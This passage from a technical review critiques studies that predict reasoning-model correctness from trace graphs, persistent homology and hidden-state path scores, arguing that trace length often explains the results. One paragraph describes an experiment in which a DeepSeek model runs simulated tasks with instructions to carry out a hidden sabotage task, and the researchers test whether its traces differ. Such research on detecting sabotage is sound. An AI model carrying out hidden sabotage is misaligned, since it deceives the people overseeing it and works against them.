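In Joy's problem, the reasoning model fixed an error by returning to an earlier calculation. Minegishi and colleagues interpret cycles as a sign of this kind of reconsideration, but they also link redundant cycles to overthinking, where a model keeps working on something it has already settled. The graph doesn't distinguish between the two. If the reasoning model had calculated 300 minutes correctly the first time and then checked it, the trace would probably have visited the same clusters in the same order.

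DeepSeek-R1, the teacher of the distilled models, often repeats itself. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1 keeps re-examining assumptions it has already checked several times, and calls this rumination. R1 ruminated more on harder problems, as measured by both repeated five-word sequences and vocabulary diversity. Rumination could explain the increase in cycles on harder problems at least as well as useful reconsideration could.

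Extreme repetition is a failure. *LCoT-GV* (2026), which builds graphs from the text of long solutions to verify their steps, notes that reasoning models sometimes repeat a step or sequence of steps hundreds or thousands of times. A trace that repeats the same three sentences 300 times, with each sentence in its own cluster, has a cycle count of 299. That would be among the highest counts in any benchmark, but the trace would most likely never reach an answer. A few such traces can raise a model's mean cycle count considerably, so the median would be a safer summary.

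Cycles in the graphs of Minegishi and colleagues arise because the clustering treats two separate moments as one node. They indicate that the hidden states at those moments were similar, not that the logic was circular. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) argues that a graph of logical dependence, by contrast, can't contain cycles, because a model writes each step using only the question and earlier steps.

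Text labels can recover some of the distinctions that the clustering loses. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a language model to compare pairs of steps and label whether the second repeats the first or reflects on the process, for instance by checking it. One could use these labels to count checks and repetitions separately.

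*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach and does test it against correctness. It labels parts of the text by function, such as reading, analysing or verifying, in 500 traces from five open reasoning models, and records which function follows which. In a logistic regression with a penalty that removes weak predictors, moves from reading to verifying and from answering to verifying were associated with correct answers. So *where* a check occurs seems to matter. However, the second association may instead reflect question difficulty, because a trace can only include a check of its answer if it reaches one, and traces on easy questions do so more often.

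### Graphs in a shared text space

Most of the Tokyo group behind the original study returned to reasoning graphs a few months later in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, by supervised fine-tuning on another model's reasoning traces, or by both, with fine-tuning first. The models had 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the problems came mostly from AIME and AMC, another American competition.

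This time the nodes came from text. An external embedding model turned every sentence into a vector according to its meaning, and K-means grouped the vectors into 2,000 clusters. Matsutani and colleagues explain that they made the change because the hidden states of different models lie in different spaces, so graphs built from them are hard to compare directly. This objection also applies to the earlier comparison of model sizes. The text embeddings provide a shared space, but the new graphs describe only what the models wrote, not their activations.

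Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning both increased the share of four-node patterns that contain a cycle. All the trained models had similar shares, but their accuracy differed widely. Matsutani and colleagues, who proposed the measure, conclude that local structure alone can't fully explain performance. This result is probably the strongest evidence against simply treating cycles as a sign of success.

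The graph's overall shape was a more promising predictor of accuracy. Accuracy was higher where nodes were easier to reach from one another and lower where the graph split into separate communities. But reinforcement learning and fine-tuning changed other properties in opposite directions. Reinforcement learning concentrated visits in a few nodes, making visit frequency fall about 2.5 times as steeply from the most-visited node to the least, while fine-tuning reduced the slope to about a third of its original value. A strong concentration of visits is therefore not a general sign of a well-trained reasoning model.

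Each graph also combines 256 responses to the same problem, so it doesn't describe any individual trace. If one response moves from cluster A to cluster B and another moves from B to A, the combined graph has a cycle even though neither response returned to its starting cluster. Longer responses contribute more arrows, which makes nodes easier to reach. The correlation with accuracy therefore applies to a model's behaviour on a problem, and can't help anyone choose among the 256 responses.

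### Persistent homology of single traces

Persistent homology, a method from topology, can describe a trace without sorting its steps into clusters. It treats the steps as points and links any two within some distance of each other. As that distance grows from zero, separate groups merge, and holes appear and later fill in. The method records the distance at which each group or hole appears and disappears. For four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, links form along the sides at distance 1 and leave a hole in the middle. Links across the diagonals fill the hole at about 1.41, so it persists over a range of about 0.41.

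A hole of this kind differs from a cycle in a reasoning graph. A trace can produce a hole by visiting each of the four corners once, with no revisits, while alternating between two corners gives many revisits but no hole. The standard method uses only the distances between points, so shuffling the steps doesn't change the result.

Tan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Reasoning*, applied the method to traces from eight models on 180 AIME problems from 2020 to 2025. They used text embeddings of the sentences, not hidden states. They measured the quality of each trace, rather than the correctness of its answer, by matching its sentences in order to those of human-written solutions and averaging the similarity of the matched sentences. A trace can score well on this measure despite ending in a wrong answer, or badly because its correct solution is unlike the human-written ones.

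Topological features accounted for 23.6% of the variation in this score on average, compared with 6.4% for the graph measures of Minegishi and colleagues. Much of the gap comes from the number of features. The topological regressions had 25 predictors for 180 traces, while the graph regressions had six, and 25 columns of random numbers would account for about 14% of the variation. After adjustment for the number of predictors, the averages fall to 11.2% and 3.2%. The topological features also include trace length directly, as the number of sentences, while the graph measures include it only indirectly.

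Apart from the change to text embeddings, the comparison is also a poor test of the original graphs because it forms clusters differently. The pseudocode in *The Shape of Reasoning* clusters each trace separately instead of sharing clusters across all questions. It uses 200 clusters, or one per sentence if the trace has fewer than 200 sentences. A trace of up to 200 sentences therefore gets a separate cluster for each distinct sentence, and it can return to a node only by repeating a sentence more or less exactly. A longer trace must return to a node because it has more sentences than clusters.

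The presence of a loop thus mostly indicates whether a trace has more than 200 sentences. In the regression over all models, with the other graph measures held fixed, traces with a loop scored 0.022 lower on a scale where the average was about 0.43. This probably means that very long or repetitive traces resemble concise human solutions a little less, not that cycles are harmful. The number of returns had no measurable effect.

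Tan and colleagues conclude that good traces keep to a coherent main line, make short and varied checks, and avoid large detours late in the trace. They warn that a different embedding model or way of splitting the text can create or remove holes without any change in the reasoning. Their results also justify caution, because the topological features accounted for only 7.3% of the variation when they reduced the features to 18 groups and fitted all eight models together.

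*Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis* (2025), which uses persistent homology, reports that more complex topology goes with higher accuracy, but also that successful reasoning has simpler topology with fewer redundant cycles. Both could be true if the first holds between groups of traces and the second within them, much as cycles increase as accuracy rises across models but decrease as it rises across benchmarks. The sign of a correlation is hard to use without knowing which traces are being compared.

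### Fixing the length

*Reasoning is topologically simple* (Kapulkin and Kershaw, 2026) uses neither hidden states nor embeddings. It removes very common words, then links the remaining words that appear in the same sentence. Suppose one sentence uses "odd" and "square", another "square" and "remainder", and a third "odd" and "remainder". The three words now form a ring with a hole in it. A fourth sentence that uses all three fills the hole. The paper adds up how many sentences each hole lasts and divides the total by the average for shuffled versions of the same text, which is the strongest control for length in this line of work. Unlike the persistent homology above, this method depends on the order of the sentences.

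They applied it to 48 open-weight models on the 30 AIME problems of 2026, using only the first 100 sentences of every trace. More capable models had simpler topology, with a rank correlation of −0.444 between the measure and a general index of model capability. In 69% of 196 pairs of models from the same lab, the stronger model had the simpler topology. So when traces have equal length, greater capability goes with fewer or shorter-lived holes. This doesn't support the idea that capable reasoning has a more complex structure in general. It is still compatible with the finding that larger models have more cycles, because a hole between words is different from a return to a hidden-state cluster.

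To compare traces of equal length, Kapulkin and Kershaw discarded those with fewer than 100 sentences, which introduced a selection effect. Nearly all traces would remain for a model that writes at length, but only the longest would remain for a model that writes briefly, and those probably come from the problems that were hardest for it. The models' scores may therefore be based on problems of different difficulty.

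Kapulkin and Kershaw also compared one model with itself, which removes differences between models. A DeepSeek model worked on 26 simulated office and household tasks, either normally or with instructions to also carry out a hidden sabotage task. After cutting the traces for each task to equal length, they found simpler topology in the normal runs on 19 of the 26 tasks. This comparison again did not measure success, and the sabotage instructions gave the model an extra topic to write about, which could change the links between words without making the reasoning worse. Kapulkin and Kershaw describe the relation as a statistical tendency and reject using it to test whether any single text is correct.

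Two studies do use a model's internals to draw graphs of individual traces, but neither draws the kind of graph that Minegishi and colleagues proposed. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) clusters the steps of a trace by the pattern of similarities among their last-layer hidden states, instead of by their average position, and treats the result as a sequence of reasoning states. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) draws a separate graph for each written step, with internal features as nodes and their causal influence on one another as arrows, and trains a classifier to predict whether that step is correct. Because each of these graphs covers only one step, it can't show which states the trace visited earlier or whether it returned to them.

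## Distance and direction scores computed without training

Computing a score from each trace's hidden states and checking whether correct and failed traces score differently is a more direct test of whether a path predicts success. Vilas and colleagues do this with three simple formulas, so they don't need to train a classifier on labelled examples. All three scores separate correct from failed traces better than chance, but they also change with the length of the trace, which makes the result harder to interpret.

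### Net, cumulative and aligned change

The path runs over 500-token averages, so a trace with N segments has N points at each layer and N − 1 steps between them. Call the steps v₂, …, v_N and let u be the vector from the first point to the last. Then, at one layer,

net change = ‖u‖ / N

cumulative change = ‖v₂‖ + … + ‖v_N‖

aligned change = the average cosine of the angle between each step and u

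Cumulative change is therefore the path length. For example, the path (0,0), (3,0), (3,4), (0,4) has four points and ends 4 units from its start, so its net change is 4/4 = 1. Its steps have lengths 3, 4 and 3, so its cumulative change is 10. The middle step points in the same direction as u and the other two are perpendicular to u, so the aligned change is 1/3.

The final score is the average over all layers. Net and cumulative change are in activation units, so the layers with the largest vectors dominate their averages. Aligned change has no unit, and its average weights all layers equally.

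Vilas and colleagues tested three reasoning models of about 14 billion parameters: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3-14B. Each model wrote five traces of up to 31,768 tokens for every problem in three sets. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. AIME 2025 has 30 competition problems, and TSP has 180 travelling-salesman problems, which ask for a short route through 6 to 13 places.

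### How well the scores predict correctness

The mean AUROCs over the nine combinations of model and problem set were:

| Score | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Net change | 0.71 |
| Cumulative change, sign reversed | 0.74 |
| Aligned change | 0.73 |
| Cross-layer magnitude | 0.58 |
| Cross-layer angle | 0.67 |
| Gap between the top two answer tokens | 0.59 |
| Perplexity of the answer token | 0.49 |
| Entropy of the answer token | 0.44 |

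The two cross-layer scores measure how the states change across layers instead of along the trace, and the scores in the last three rows measure the model's confidence in its answer. Cross-layer angle averages not far below the new scores but varies more, ranging from 0.39 to 0.88, while none of the new scores falls below 0.62.

This comparison puts entropy at a disadvantage because the paper doesn't reverse its sign, though it does for cumulative change. High entropy means an uncertain answer, so correct traces should have low values. Reversing the sign gives entropy an average of 0.56, still well below the path scores. On GPQA with Phi-4-reasoning-plus, however, reversed entropy reaches 0.77, compared with 0.74 for each of the three path scores.

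Vilas and colleagues also report average rank correlations with accuracy of +0.28 for net change, −0.38 for cumulative change and +0.32 for aligned change. They conclude that steady progress towards the final state is more strongly linked to success than the overall size of the change. The individual correlations in their appendix don't support that ranking, because they average about 0.37 for both net and aligned change.

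The appendix also has errors. Its correlations for Phi-4-reasoning-plus on TSP nearly match those for the DeepSeek model on AIME, row by row. At least one of these correlations is impossible. The table pairs a rank correlation of 0.43 with an AUROC of 0.625, but when the outcome is simply right or wrong, that AUROC limits the correlation to about 0.22. The AUROCs are probably more reliable.

### How the scores change with the number of segments

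Cumulative change is a path length, so it grows roughly in proportion to trace length unless the steps shrink. Dividing net change by N is meant "to control for trace length", which works only if the distance between the first and last points grows in proportion to N, as it does when a path drifts steadily in one direction. In a random walk, that distance grows with the square root of N, so dividing by N overcorrects and gives longer traces lower scores.

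Aligned change is closely related to directness. If all the steps at a layer have the same size, the two are equal, and both fall as about N^(−1/2) for a random walk. Here are the values for a walk that takes one random step per token and is then averaged over 500-token segments, in units of the typical step between averages:

| Trace length | Segments | Cumulative change | Net change | Aligned change |
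|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens | 10 | 9 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 tokens | 20 | 19 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 20,000 tokens | 40 | 39 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The three walks differ only in length. If failed traces are longer than correct ones, undirected movement alone is enough to give failed traces higher cumulative change, lower net change and lower aligned change, the same three differences Vilas and colleagues found.

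Because net change is divided by N, the number of segments, a short trace can score high without ending very far from its start. Suppose a correct trace ends 12 units from its start after 10 segments, and a failed one ends 24 units away after 40 segments. Their net changes are 1.2 and 0.6, although the failed trace ended twice as far away. The finding that correct traces have higher net change therefore shows that they end further away per segment, but it doesn't establish the paper's claim that they "cover greater distances in latent space".

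The three scores had similar AUROCs on GPQA and AIME, within about 0.06 of one another for every model. We would expect this if all three depended on length, though a real difference in the paths could have the same effect. On TSP, cumulative change had the highest AUROC for all three models.

### The missing trace-length baseline

The obvious check is to compute the AUROC of trace length itself, but Vilas and colleagues don't report it in the main text or appendices of their October 2025 paper. In the abstract of a later version, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, they no longer claim to beat cross-layer measures, only output-based confidence measures.

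Other studies suggest that length would have been hard to beat as a predictor. In *U-Space* (2026), the median length of failed traces was 1.33 to 4.79 times that of correct ones on all four benchmarks, although the two distributions overlapped substantially. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) proposes using length itself as a measure of confidence. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), length reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93 on MATH-500 across eight models. It did about as well for models without reasoning training (0.878 on average) as for models with it (0.872), which contradicted the study's preregistered prediction.

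We can't directly compare these figures with those of Vilas and colleagues, because the models and most of the problems differ. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026) provides the closest comparison. It tested smaller Qwen3 models on the same GPQA questions and did include token count as a baseline. Token count had an AUROC of 0.66 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.68 for the 8-billion-parameter model. For the 14-billion-parameter model, Vilas and colleagues report 0.67, 0.66 and 0.64 for their three scores. The two studies used different sampling settings and length limits, so the three scores could still have a small advantage over length, but nothing here suggests a large one.

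In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors*, length's AUROC fell by between 0.08 and 0.22 on a benchmark it wasn't fitted on, the largest drop of any signal measured. Scores that get their predictive power from length may transfer just as poorly.

### Choosing among answers to one question

The AUROCs above are pooled across questions. With five traces per question, each question yields at most six pairs of one correct and one failed trace, so pairs from the same question make up less than 1% of all pairs on GPQA and TSP, and at most about 3% on AIME. Choosing among several answers to the *same* question is a stronger test, because question difficulty can't help with the choice.

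Vilas and colleagues built such a selection rule, in which the model writes one trace at a time. If a trace's score passes a threshold, the rule accepts its answer and stops. If none of five traces passes, the rule takes a majority vote. They set the threshold on 30% of the problems and tested the rule on the other 70%, repeating this for three different splits.

On average, the rule used 48% fewer tokens than a majority vote over five traces, and in the best case about 70% fewer. The reported accuracy gain averaged 2.6 percentage points, with individual results ranging from −1.4 to +14.1.

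The token savings are weak evidence that the scores can pick out correct traces, since any rule that often accepts the first answer saves tokens. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus on GPQA, the rule using aligned change accepted a trace early on 45% of the questions and was right on 88% of those, but its overall accuracy was 69.6%, slightly below the 70.2% of the majority vote. The threshold had mostly found the easier questions, which a score that depended only on the question could also have done.

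Higher accuracy would be better evidence, but most of the accuracy gain comes from AIME. Averaged over models and scores, the gain was about 0.2 points on GPQA, 1.6 on TSP and 5.6 on AIME. Qwen3-14B on AIME accounts for half of the total gain, and without it the average gain is about 1.3 points.

The AIME figures are also the noisiest. Each test set had 21 problems, but the majority-vote accuracies of 56.67%, 80% and 70% correspond to 17, 24 and 21 correct out of the full 30. The paper seems to score the rule on the test sets and the vote on all 30 problems, so some of the gain may depend on which problems were in the test sets.

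A single randomly chosen trace would also have been a helpful baseline. With net change, the DeepSeek model needed only 1.22 traces per AIME problem, so its answer usually came from the first trace. When most attempts share the same mistake, a random trace can be right more often than the majority. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of single traces, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the score.

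### Would the shortest trace do as well?

Length can still help to choose among answers to one question. *ShorterBetter* (2025) sampled ten answers to each of 150 mathematics problems from two distilled DeepSeek models and kept the problems with both right and wrong answers. Wrong answers were on average 5,541 tokens longer than right answers to the same problem for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 5,910 tokens longer for the 7-billion-parameter model. If each step is a 500-token segment, wrong answers have about 11 or 12 more steps, each of which adds to cumulative change.

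Vilas and colleagues did test length in this setting, by always choosing the shortest of the five traces. It did 1.4 points worse than the majority vote on average, and they conclude that length alone is unreliable. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Model | GPQA | AIME 2025 | TSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +1.0 | −6.7 | +1.3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | −1.0 | −10.0 | −2.5 |
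| Qwen3-14B | +0.5 | +10.0 | −5.6 |

These results suggest that the path scores do more than pick the shortest trace. On AIME, the path scores roughly matched or beat the majority vote for the first two models, while choosing the shortest trace lost two and three problems, respectively. But for Qwen3-14B, where the path scores gained most, the shortest trace reached 80% accuracy, about the same as net change (79.4%) and aligned change (80.9%). Only cumulative change was clearly better, at 84.1%.

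The comparison also favors the path scores, which used a threshold tuned to each model and problem set, and a majority vote when no trace met it. The shortest-trace rule had neither, so it used a single trace's answer even when all five traces were long. A fair test would accept the first trace below a tuned token count and take a majority vote if there isn't one.

Length seems to work better when combined with voting. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that a vote among the three traces that finish first beat ordinary majority voting at every compute budget, though taking only the first to finish was preferable when compute was scarce. Vilas and colleagues combined their own scores with voting but did not do the same with length.

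### Selection after 2,000 tokens

In another experiment, Vilas and colleagues had the model start five traces in parallel, then kept one after 2,000 tokens and stopped the others. Every trace has four segments at that point, so N cannot affect which one is chosen. This makes the experiment a cleaner test than choosing among finished traces.

The chosen traces beat the majority vote in seven of the nine combinations. The paper reports an average gain of 2.1 points and an average token saving of 61%. Dropping any four of the five traces would have produced most of that saving. The accuracy gain is more interesting, because it would be hard to beat a majority vote with a single trace chosen so early without some information about the attempt itself.

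However, this experiment did involve training a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict correctness from the path scores. The AIME accuracies correspond to 19, 25 and 22 of all 30 problems, so the evaluation covered the whole set. The paper doesn't explain how the classifier's training traces were kept separate from those it chose among. If it was trained on traces from the same problems, the gains could be too high. On AIME, the gains were two problems for one model and one problem for each of the others.

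The untrained scores also worked on unfinished traces, though less well. Aligned change wasn't part of this test because it needs the last segment. Net and cumulative change passed an AUROC of 0.6 within the first 4,000 tokens. Some of the signal therefore remains when all traces have the same number of segments. These AUROCs are also pooled, so the speed of the first few segments may still reflect the type of question.

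### Larger changes per token on correct traces

Furuya and Tanimura measured the path at every token instead of averaging over 500 tokens. They first compared Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which isn't trained to reason at length. In the reasoning model, the hidden state tended to change more from one token to the next on correct traces than on failed ones. This difference was largest near the end of the trace and spread over many of the higher layers. Llama showed little difference between correct and failed traces.

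This result is compatible with what Vilas and colleagues found for cumulative change, although the two seem opposed. Path length is the number of tokens times the average distance moved per token. If a correct trace of 6,000 tokens moves 11 units per token, it travels 66,000 units. A failed trace of 15,000 tokens that moves 10 units per token travels 150,000. The correct trace is 10% faster but covers less than half the distance. The trace with more tokens has the larger cumulative change whenever traces differ more in token count than in speed.

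A state can also jump back and forth from one token to the next while its average over 500 tokens hardly changes, so a high speed per token doesn't imply a high speed per segment.

Furuya and Tanimura turned their observation into a score called StALT. For each token, StALT takes the distance from the previous token's state at every layer and averages these distances, giving more weight to the layers where the token's own state changes most from one layer to the next. It then averages over all tokens. The weights are very uneven. For the Qwen3 models on MATH-500, putting all the weight on the single layer with the largest change left the AUROC the same, so in practice StALT measures speed at one layer per token.

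### What a common length removes

To compare traces of different lengths, Furuya and Tanimura rescaled each one to relative positions from start to end, so a long trace doesn't get a larger value just because it has more tokens. Rescaling doesn't remove effects of absolute position, because the midpoint is token 2,000 in a 4,000-token trace but token 8,000 in a 16,000-token trace.

Suppose that speed depends only on the token's position in the text and falls steadily from 1.2 at the start to 0.8 at token 16,000. A correct trace of 4,000 tokens and a failed trace of 16,000 would then compare as follows:

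| Relative position | Correct trace | Failed trace | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| Middle | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| End | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

After rescaling, the correct trace shows larger changes than the incorrect one, mostly near the end, as Furuya and Tanimura report. But both traces follow the same curve, and the correct one stops earlier. It is not yet known whether speed falls with position in these models, but aligning the traces by token number would test this.

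The length limit could produce a similar effect. Furuya and Tanimura stopped most models at 16,384 tokens. A trace that hits the limit ends mid-reasoning, while a finished one ends with an answer. This difference can't fully explain StALT's performance, since it worked about as well without the answer tokens.

StALT also had some predictive power when computed using only the first quarter of each trace. On MATH-500, its AUROC was then 0.63 to 0.69 for the three larger Qwen3 models, compared with 0.69 to 0.78 for full traces. But the first quarter is again defined relative to the trace's final length, so it covers more tokens in longer traces, and an operator can't tell when it has ended while the model is still writing.

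### StALT against token count

Furuya and Tanimura report the baseline that Vilas and colleagues left out. Averaging their AUROCs within two groups of reasoning models gives:

| Benchmark | Qwen3: token count | Qwen3: StALT | Others: token count | Others: StALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| GSM8K | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
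| MMLU-Pro, science and engineering | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| MMLU-Pro, other subjects | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

StALT predicted correctness slightly better than token count for the three Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters), the family in which the pattern was first seen. For the other two models, SmolLM3-3B and gpt-oss-20b, token count did better on every benchmark. Token count is therefore the better choice for predicting correctness with an unfamiliar model.

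Two scores with the same AUROC can still carry different information. To test whether StALT adds information beyond length, Furuya and Tanimura grouped traces of similar length and found that StALT still predicted correctness within the groups. They report this check only for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500. Length still varies within these coarse groups, and the traces in each group answer different questions. Gjølbye and colleagues use similar length matching, but only to check their main correction, a regression on length.

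Furuya and Tanimura also tried replacing distance with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two neighbouring states and ignores their size. They concluded that the signal lies mainly in the size of the movement rather than its direction, because the AUROCs for Qwen3 often fell well below 0.5. But a score with an AUROC that low is still predictive when its sign is reversed, so direction also carries a good deal of the signal. On GSM8K, reversing the sign changes the AUROCs from 0.19, 0.17 and 0.16 to 0.81, 0.83 and 0.84, practically the same as StALT. Correct traces had neighbouring states that pointed in less similar directions. On MATH-500, the reversed values were 0.64 to 0.67, somewhat below StALT.

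### Changing the amount of reasoning

Furuya and Tanimura interpret StALT as a measure of how much reasoning a model does internally, and tested this by changing the model or the prompt. On 472 mathematics problems with integer answers, StALT was lowest for the Qwen3-4B base model, higher for the reasoning-trained model with its thinking mode off, and highest with thinking on. Accuracy also rose.

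On GPQA, by contrast, the model had its highest StALT with thinking off, when it wrote the least. Turning thinking on raised accuracy substantially and nearly tripled the output length, but StALT fell to the base model's level. Furuya and Tanimura suggest that long GPQA traces contain many tokens devoted to recalling facts, which lower the average. That is possible, but StALT would also fall if speed decreased as the text got longer.

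Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on worked solutions to the mathematics problems lowered StALT while accuracy on those problems rose slightly. On GPQA, the same fine-tuning lowered both. A higher StALT therefore doesn't reliably indicate higher accuracy when the model changes, even where StALT separates correct from failed traces within one model.

Some prompts also included part or all of a worked solution. Accuracy rose as more of the solution was included. Average StALT fell when the prompt contained half of the solution and returned almost to its starting level when it contained all of it. But StALT declined in both correct and failed traces when each group was measured separately. The overall average recovered only because more traces were correct, and correct traces have higher StALT.

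## Curvature and turning-angle scores

Reasoning with repeated self-doubt seems to go back and forth, so five studies have tried to predict failure from how much a path bends. The paths run over tokens, layers or conversation turns. Most of the studies call this bending "curvature", but their formulas differ so much that the same path can count as straight in one study and bent in another.

### Progress and stability over tokens

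In *Beyond Scalars*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat each trace as a path with one point per token, taken at the final layer, and describe it by its "progress" and "stability". They claim that correct traces travel far along a stable path, while failed ones stall and keep changing direction.

The method first transforms the hidden states so that the distance between two states equals the distance between the raw scores the model would give to every possible next token. It then uses traces with known outcomes to find the eight directions in which C⁺ − λC⁻ is largest. Here C⁺ and C⁻ are the average covariance matrices of the steps in correct and failed traces, respectively, and λ scales C⁻ to the same overall size as C⁺. The path z keeps only the coordinates along these directions.

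With vₜ for a step and aₜ = vₜ₊₁ − vₜ for the difference between consecutive steps, the scores for a trace of T tokens are

M = ‖z_T − z₀‖ / T

K = the average of √(‖vₜ‖²‖aₜ‖² − (vₜ·aₜ)²) / ‖vₜ‖³

M measures progress. It is Vilas and colleagues' net change, calculated over tokens instead of segments. K measures instability by averaging the path's curvature, although Jiang and colleagues often call it "curvature change". To combine the scores, they fit one bell-shaped distribution to the M and K of correct traces and another to those of failed traces, then check which fits a new trace better. The method therefore needs labelled traces, though its performance levelled off at about 400.

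The tests covered school and competition mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), science questions (TheoremQA and GPQA), social situations (Social IQA) and the morals of fables. Each model wrote ten traces per question, and Jiang and colleagues dropped any that never finished. All traces for a question went into either the calibration set or the test set, so the method never saw a test question in advance. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the six datasets:

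| Model | M and K | M only | K only | Linear classifier on last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

M predicted correct answers better than K, the bending score, in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. Together, the two scores beat a linear classifier on the last token's hidden state by about 0.03 on average.

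That margin is uncertain, because some of the test sets seem to have been tiny. For Qwen3-4B on TheoremQA, the AUROCs of all seven competing methods match multiples of 1/110 to four decimal places, as they would with ten correct and eleven failed traces. An AUROC of 0.75 from so few traces has a standard error of about 0.11. The combined score's AUROC of 0.7638 isn't a multiple of 1/110, so it must come from other traces or from an average of several runs.

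### What K responds to

The formula for K simplifies to ‖vₜ₊₁‖ sin θ / ‖vₜ‖², where θ is the turning angle. If all steps have size s, this is sin θ / s, which is largest for a right-angle turn and zero for a full reversal. A path that jumped back and forth between two points would therefore have a K of 0, although Jiang and colleagues interpret a high K as a "hesitation loop", in which the model alternates between exploring and doubting.

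Token paths usually turn by more than 90 degrees, where sin θ falls as the turn gets sharper. Hosseini and Fedorenko found turns of about 100 to 130 degrees for sentences, and sin θ falls from 0.98 to 0.77 over that range. If paths in the eight chosen directions turn by similar angles, a lower K goes with sharper turns, not smoother ones.

K also depends on scale, although Jiang and colleagues write that dividing by ‖vₜ‖³ makes it scale-invariant. The numerator grows with the square of the scale and the denominator with the cube. Doubling every coordinate therefore halves K, and it also doubles M. Enlarging any path would thus produce higher progress and lower curvature, the combination they present as the signature of correct reasoning.

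Correct traces may well take larger steps in this space, partly because Jiang and colleagues built it from the eight directions in which the steps of correct traces vary most relative to those of failed traces. Furuya and Tanimura also found larger steps between tokens on correct traces of Qwen3 models, without selecting directions. This doesn't invalidate the AUROCs, which come from held-out questions, but it leaves open whether correct traces bend less. Reporting the turning angles themselves would show whether they do.

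To support their interpretation, Jiang and colleagues labeled each token's state "reflection", "exploration" or "certainty", based on the words the model was most likely to write next. Words like "wait" and "recheck" indicated reflection, "but" and "however" exploration, and "first", "then" and "therefore" certainty. In failed traces, 37% of moves from exploration led to reflection, compared with 25% in correct traces. These moves also had the highest curvature. A sudden rise in the score for "wait" is itself a movement in a space built from next-token scores, so some link between words and geometry is expected. Counting such words in the text would be a good baseline and would also work on closed models.

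### Length and difficulty in the token study

Jiang and colleagues examine how displacement grows with trace length, though they don't report an AUROC for length itself. They sampled 16 traces per question from the DeepSeek model and plotted the distance between each trace's first and last points against its number of tokens, T. Distance grew roughly as T^0.82 for correct traces and T^0.53 for failed ones. They interpret this to mean that correct reasoning moves in a consistent direction, while failed reasoning is close to a random walk, whose distance grows as T^0.5.

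Both exponents are below 1, so dividing by T overcorrects for length, as it can for net change, and M partly measures trace length. By these figures, M is about 22% lower for correct traces that are four times as long, and about 48% lower for failed ones.

The gap between the exponents is more interesting, because length alone can't cause it. If two groups follow different curves, their displacements differ even between traces of the same length. However, the plot combines all six datasets. Fables probably produce short traces and competition problems long ones, so the mix of questions changes with trace length, and it may change differently for correct and failed traces. According to the appendix, each length bin includes traces within 10,000 tokens of its centre. Unless that is a misprint, neighbouring bins contain nearly the same traces.

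An appendix derives the two growth rates by assuming that steady drift dominates correct reasoning and random noise dominates failed reasoning. The derivation therefore doesn't explain why correctness should be associated with drift.

To control for difficulty, Jiang and colleagues grouped questions by the number of steps in the reference solution. For the DeepSeek model, the score's AUROC was 0.775 for short solutions, 0.748 for medium ones and 0.766 for long ones, so it doesn't depend on mixing one-step questions with ten-step ones. They conclude that the score works regardless of complexity and length, but this grouping doesn't control for the length of the traces themselves. They had ten traces per question, so they could also have calculated AUROCs within each question, a much stronger control, but they report only pooled ones.

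### Size and angle across layers

A longer response doesn't add steps to a path across layers, which removes the simplest way for length to affect directness.

Wang and colleagues call such a path a Chain-of-Embedding. With h_l for the average state of all output tokens at layer l, they measure the size of each step from h_l to h_(l+1) and the angle between those two states. They divide each by its value between the input and the last layer, then average over the L steps. The size feature is thus

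(‖h₁ − h₀‖ + … + ‖h_L − h_(L−1)‖) / (L × ‖h_L − h₀‖)

which is 1/(L × directness). Wang and colleagues found higher values for correct responses in mathematics, reasoning, factual knowledge and reading comprehension, using Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Correct responses therefore take a *less* direct route through the layers.

The angle feature compares the directions of two states as seen from the origin, whereas a turning angle compares the directions of two steps. For example, the path (10,0), (11,0), (11,1) makes a right-angle turn, but the angles between its states are 0 and 5 degrees. The path (−1,1), (0,1), (1,1) is straight, but both its angles are 45 degrees. Correct responses had smaller angles, which Wang and colleagues link to distance from the origin. The middle-layer states of incorrect responses lie closer to the origin, so a step of the same size changes their direction more.

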